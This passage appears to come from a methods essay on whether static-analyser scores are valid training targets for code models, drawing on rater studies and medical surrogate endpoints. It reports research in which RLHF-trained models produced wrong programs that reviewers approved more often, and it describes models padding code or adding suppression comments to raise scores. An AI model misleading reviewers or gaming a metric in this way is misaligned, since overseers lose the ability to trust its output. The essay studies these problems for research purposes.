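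Ratings on a scale have a similar problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the whole scale. The paper suggests asking people to rate some items twice and randomising the order. In a code study, each rater could see a tenth of the pairs again on another day, with the two programs swapped. This would measure how consistent the rater is and whether they favour one side of the screen.

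Mittal and colleagues tested 13 language models as judges of code, and even the best agreed with developers only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than guessing would. Many judges changed their choice when the two programs swapped places. In code completion, they gave too little weight to clarity, the quality at issue here. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, but Kadam's newer judge agreed much better with his two raters. A model judge can help researchers decide which experiments are worth running with human raters, but it can't establish whether people prefer the code.

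### Hiding the score

Raters shouldn't see the analyser's score, because it influences their opinion of the code. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 45 software engineering students and analysed the results of 43. The students all worked out what the same three Java methods returned and then rated how hard each method was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Next to the code, the screen showed a made-up "understandability" value, which was 4 for half of the students and 8 for the others.

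Students who saw a score of 4 gave the methods an average rating of 5.1, and those who saw an 8 gave them 6.9. This 1.8-point difference is almost half the 4-point difference between the displayed scores, and equals 1.29 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a random student from the second group would rate the same code as harder than a random student from the first about 82% of the time. The invented scores therefore had an effect at least as large as the 78.6% preference in the Bristol test.

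On average, the two groups of students worked out the results equally quickly and correctly. The displayed value therefore had no detectable effect on their performance, though with so few students the experiment could have missed a moderate one. This is a good reason to include a comprehension test, because its answers are harder to influence than opinions.

The design probably made the effect stronger than it would be in ordinary work. Before the tasks, the students saw an easy example labelled 1 and a hard one labelled 9, which suggested that the metric was reliable. But developers also tend to trust the tools they use. Raters should therefore read the code in a viewer that shows no scores, warnings or coloured underlining. The instructions matter too. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022), a follow-up, examines the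 same bias in how researchers describe the task.

### Misplaced approval

Reviewers can approve bad code even when they can't see its score. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. For programming, they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding a model when its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. Ten students then had up to ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run their own tests.

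The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after it was trained, but the share of correct programs hardly rose. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly more time on the later programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The incorrect programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. In this case, a simple complexity metric reflected a decline in the code that the approval rate did not.

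Later work has cast doubt on how Wen and colleagues produced the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training cut off the end of about a third of the programming problems. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. When they repeated one of the experiments on answering questions about stories, using the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of teaching the model to argue for wrong answers. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people.

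The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, and Wen and colleagues' programming result was only barely significant (p = 0.049). The danger remains for a study of code quality, because the students accepted nearly half of the later wrong programs, whatever caused the faults. Researchers should therefore use hidden tests to check correctness and ask people only about the qualities that tests can't measure. They can also include some pairs in which one program has a known bug and see how often raters prefer the buggy program. If raters prefer it more often when it comes from the quality-trained model, that model's style is hiding faults.

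### The models to compare

To isolate the effect of the analyser, researchers need several comparisons that each exclude a different explanation.

| Code from | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The model trained on tests alone | Reinforcement learning improved the code without the analyser |
| The model trained on tests and shuffled analyser scores | Any extra reward would have had the same effect |
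| The model trained on tests alone, choosing the best of n by analyser score | Selection achieves as much without any change to the reward |
| The model trained on tests alone, followed by automatic repairs | A simple tool can make the same improvements |

Shuffling gives each solution the analyser score of another solution in its group, so the reward keeps the same average and spread but contains no information about the code. This control matters because, in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, a reward for producing any code did almost as well on one benchmark as a reward based on Pylint. The automatic repairs could come from Ruff, which can delete unused imports. If raters no longer prefer the quality-trained code after these repairs, a team could get the same benefit without training.

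All the trained models should start from the same weights and receive the same number of training steps and samples. The best-of-n comparison should also match their compute budget, because selection uses extra computation on every task, whereas training uses it once. When Kadam compared 66 techniques at equal budgets, only one clearly beat best-of-n on its own target. Each kind of training also needs several runs with different random seeds, since a single pair of runs may differ by chance.

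For each problem, raters should compare two programs that both pass the hidden tests, because otherwise a preference may reflect bugs rather than readability. This requires extra problems, since some won't be solved by both models. If the Bristol correctness scores of 0.690 and 0.567 are shares of working programs, both models would solve 39% of problems if their successes were independent and 57% if they overlapped as much as possible. Getting 93 usable pairs would then take about 165 to 240 problems. The matched pairs leave out problems that only one model can solve, so researchers should report correctness on all problems alongside the preference.

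Studies should test several levels of optimisation, because raising a score can improve code at first but not later, as the theory of overoptimisation predicts. To test training, researchers could save the model at four points. To test selection, they could draw 1, 4, 16 and 64 programs per task and keep the highest-scoring one from each set. If raters compare each version with the same control, the results will show whether their preference for the optimised code keeps rising with the score, levels off or falls.

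### Withheld rules and a second analyser

A model trained on a set of rules will usually breach those rules less often, which shows only that the training worked. Testing the model on rules withheld from training is more informative. Suppose training reduces findings from the trained rules by 75%. If findings from the withheld rules fall by 40%, the model has probably learned something more general about tidy code. If they fall by 2%, it has learned the particular rules, which can still be useful, but only as far as each rule is useful by itself.

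The split between the rules used in training and the rules withheld for testing has to keep similar rules together. A model that stops writing unused imports may also stop writing unused variables, so withholding only one of those rules would show little. It would be better to withhold a whole family, such as the rules on complexity or exception handling, and then repeat the training with a different family withheld.

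A second analyser provides a similar check if it uses different rules from the first. Ruff includes many of Pylint's rules, so the two would agree even if both were wrong. Researchers should also count things that can raise a score without improving the code, such as added statements, suppression comments and annotations with the type `Any`. An increase in any of these along with the score would be a warning sign even if raters liked the result.

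### Removing the visible signs of care

To find out how much of a preference depends on visible style, one group of raters should see the programs as the models wrote them, and another group should see normalised versions:

1. A formatting tool gives both programs the same layout.
2. A script removes docstrings, type annotations and suppression comments from both.
3. The script also removes unused imports.
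4. The hidden tests run again, because some Python classes depend on their annotations.

After normalisation, the programs in a pair differ mainly in their names, control flow and division into functions. If raters prefer the quality-trained program in 70% of the original pairs and 60% of the normalised pairs, the features that the script removed account for half of the margin over 50%.

The lost half may still have value, since a good docstring helps the reader. To find out whether these docstrings did, another group could read each one next to its function and mark whether it adds information that isn't obvious from the function's name and parameters. A docstring such as "Process the data." would fail this test.

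### The number of comparisons

Suppose researchers want to detect a 60% preference, when 50% would mean no difference. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. The number of independent comparisons is

n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀))²

where p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.6. This gives ((0.98 + 0.41)/0.1)², or about 194. A 55% preference would take about 780 comparisons. The 53% that corresponds to Kadam's 0.07-point difference, under the assumptions used earlier, would take about 2,180.

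If each problem receives m ratings that correlate at ρ, researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same correction for dependent judgements used earlier for the Bristol test. With four ratings per problem and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9 and the total rises to about 369.

| Ratings per problem | Problems | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 2 | 127 | 254 |
| 4 | 93 | 372 |
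| 8 | 76 | 608 |

Rounding up the number of problems makes some totals slightly higher. If raters' time is the main constraint, collecting one rating for each of many problems is most efficient. Some problems still need several ratings so the study can measure agreement between raters.

Comparisons made by the same rater also correlate, because they reflect that rater's tastes. If each rater makes k comparisons and any two of those comparisons correlate at 0.05, the factor becomes 1 + (m − 1) × 0.3 + (k − 1) × 0.05. Thirty raters would then need to make about 530 comparisons in total, or 18 each. With fewer than ten raters, no number of comparisons would reach 80% power, because more judgements from the same few people don't show what other developers think. These numbers apply to a single contrast between two models, so a study with several controls and training strengths needs more ratings.

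### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes and heart disease, which take years to appear. Using the substitute saves time and money, but a drug can improve it without helping the patient.

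In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the methods, he required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists for a study of multiple sclerosis. They translate readily to code:

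| Condition in medicine | Equivalent for an analyser score |
|---|---|
| The treatment improves the clinical outcome | Training on the score improves developers' judgements |
| The treatment improves the surrogate | Training raises the score |
| The surrogate and the outcome correlate | Programs with better scores receive better judgements |
| After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect | Among programs with equal scores, it makes no difference which model wrote them |

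Testing the fourth condition reveals many of the tricks that raise a score. If a model has learned to pad its code, developers will like its programs less than other programs with the same score. The condition can also fail for a harmless reason, such as training that improves the code in ways the analyser doesn't measure.

Prentice's conditions are hard to verify. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* points out that one trial rarely has enough patients to show that no treatment effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate. A more basic difficulty is that the surrogate and the outcome may have a common cause. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes the resulting "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment can improve a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes and still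 harm patients. In code, the common cause can be a programmer's care, which leads to both docstrings and good names.

Medical statisticians therefore examine surrogates at two levels. At the patient level, they ask whether patients with a better surrogate result also have a better outcome. In cancer research, the surrogate is often progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies. Patients whose cancer stays stable for longer tend to live longer, but *Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival* notes that this may only reflect the natural course of the disease, whatever the treatment. At the trial level, they compare many trials to see whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on survival.

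A surrogate can be valid at one level but not the other. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* reports that the trial-level association between progression-free and overall survival is usually weak or moderate. Validity also depends on the disease and the setting. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* counts survival without relapse as a good surrogate for overall survival after colon cancer surgery. But the disappearance of a breast tumour after presurgical drug treatment was not shown to be a good surrogate for how long patients remain free of further events.

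### Applying the trial-level test to code

Correlations between scores and ratings of existing programs are the equivalent of patient-level evidence in medicine. Validating the score as a target requires trial-level evidence that an intervention's effect on the score predicts its effect on human judgement. Kadam's results differed sharply between the two levels. His ratings closely followed the number of findings from program to program, but they didn't rise when a loop halved the findings.

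In a trial-level analysis, each training run, loop or selection procedure counts as one trial. Researchers compare it with its own control and record two numbers: the change in the score and the change in human preference. The following figures are invented:

| Intervention | Rise in score (standard deviations) | Preference over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four | 1.0 | 62% |
| Best of sixteen | 1.7 | 68% |
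| Short training | 0.8 | 60% |
| Automatic repairs | 0.9 | 57% |
| Long training | 2.2 | 56% |
| Analyser loop | 2.0 | 48% |

For the first four interventions, the rise in score accounts for 84% of the variation in preference (R² = 0.84). For all six, it accounts for only 12%, and larger rises in score go with lower preference. A team with these results could use the score for selection and light training but not for long training or loops.

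*Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a lung cancer study, calls an R² above 0.9 excellent, above 0.75 very good, above 0.5 good, and 0.25 or less poor. It accepts a surrogate only if the values at both levels are close to 1. It also calculates the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that reliably predicts some effect on the outcome. A software team could use the same calculation to estimate how far a score has to rise before developers are likely to judge the code better.

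Half a dozen interventions are too few for a reliable answer. With ten, an observed R² of 0.75 would have a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 0.94, and with twenty the interval would still be 0.47 to 0.90. A single group is unlikely to run twenty such experiments with human raters, but several groups could pool their results if they used the same score and asked raters the same question. They could then leave out one intervention at a time and check whether the others predict its result.

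### Results for and against the score

Researchers should decide before the study which results would support using the score as a target. A reasonable standard is that developers prefer the quality-trained code when paired samples are matched for correctness, that part of this preference remains after normalisation, and that the code also improves on withheld rules without becoming less correct. The preference should also rise with the score over the range of optimisation a team intends to use. If it rises and then falls, the score is valid up to the peak, and training should stop there.

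A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself count against the score. If raters split evenly over 194 independent comparisons, the interval runs from 43% to 57%. This rules out a 60% preference but not a 55% one, which a team might still find worth having. The evidence counts against the score when the score has risen by a large amount and the whole interval lies below the smallest preference that would justify the effort. A clear preference for the control's code would count more strongly against it, as would a substantial loss of correctness.

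Mixed results may mean that only some rules belong in the reward. To identify them, researchers can take a program with a single finding, have a model clear that finding, and ask developers to compare the two versions without seeing the rule. Testing five families of rules would take about 290 independent comparisons per family, or 1,450 in all. This assumes a stricter threshold for each family, because five tests give more chances of a false alarm. Researchers should also ask developers whether they would bother to make the change themselves, because nearly everyone may prefer the version without an unnecessary pair of parentheses. Rules whose repairs developers prefer and would make themselves could stay in the reward, and the rest could still appear in a report, where developers can ignore them.
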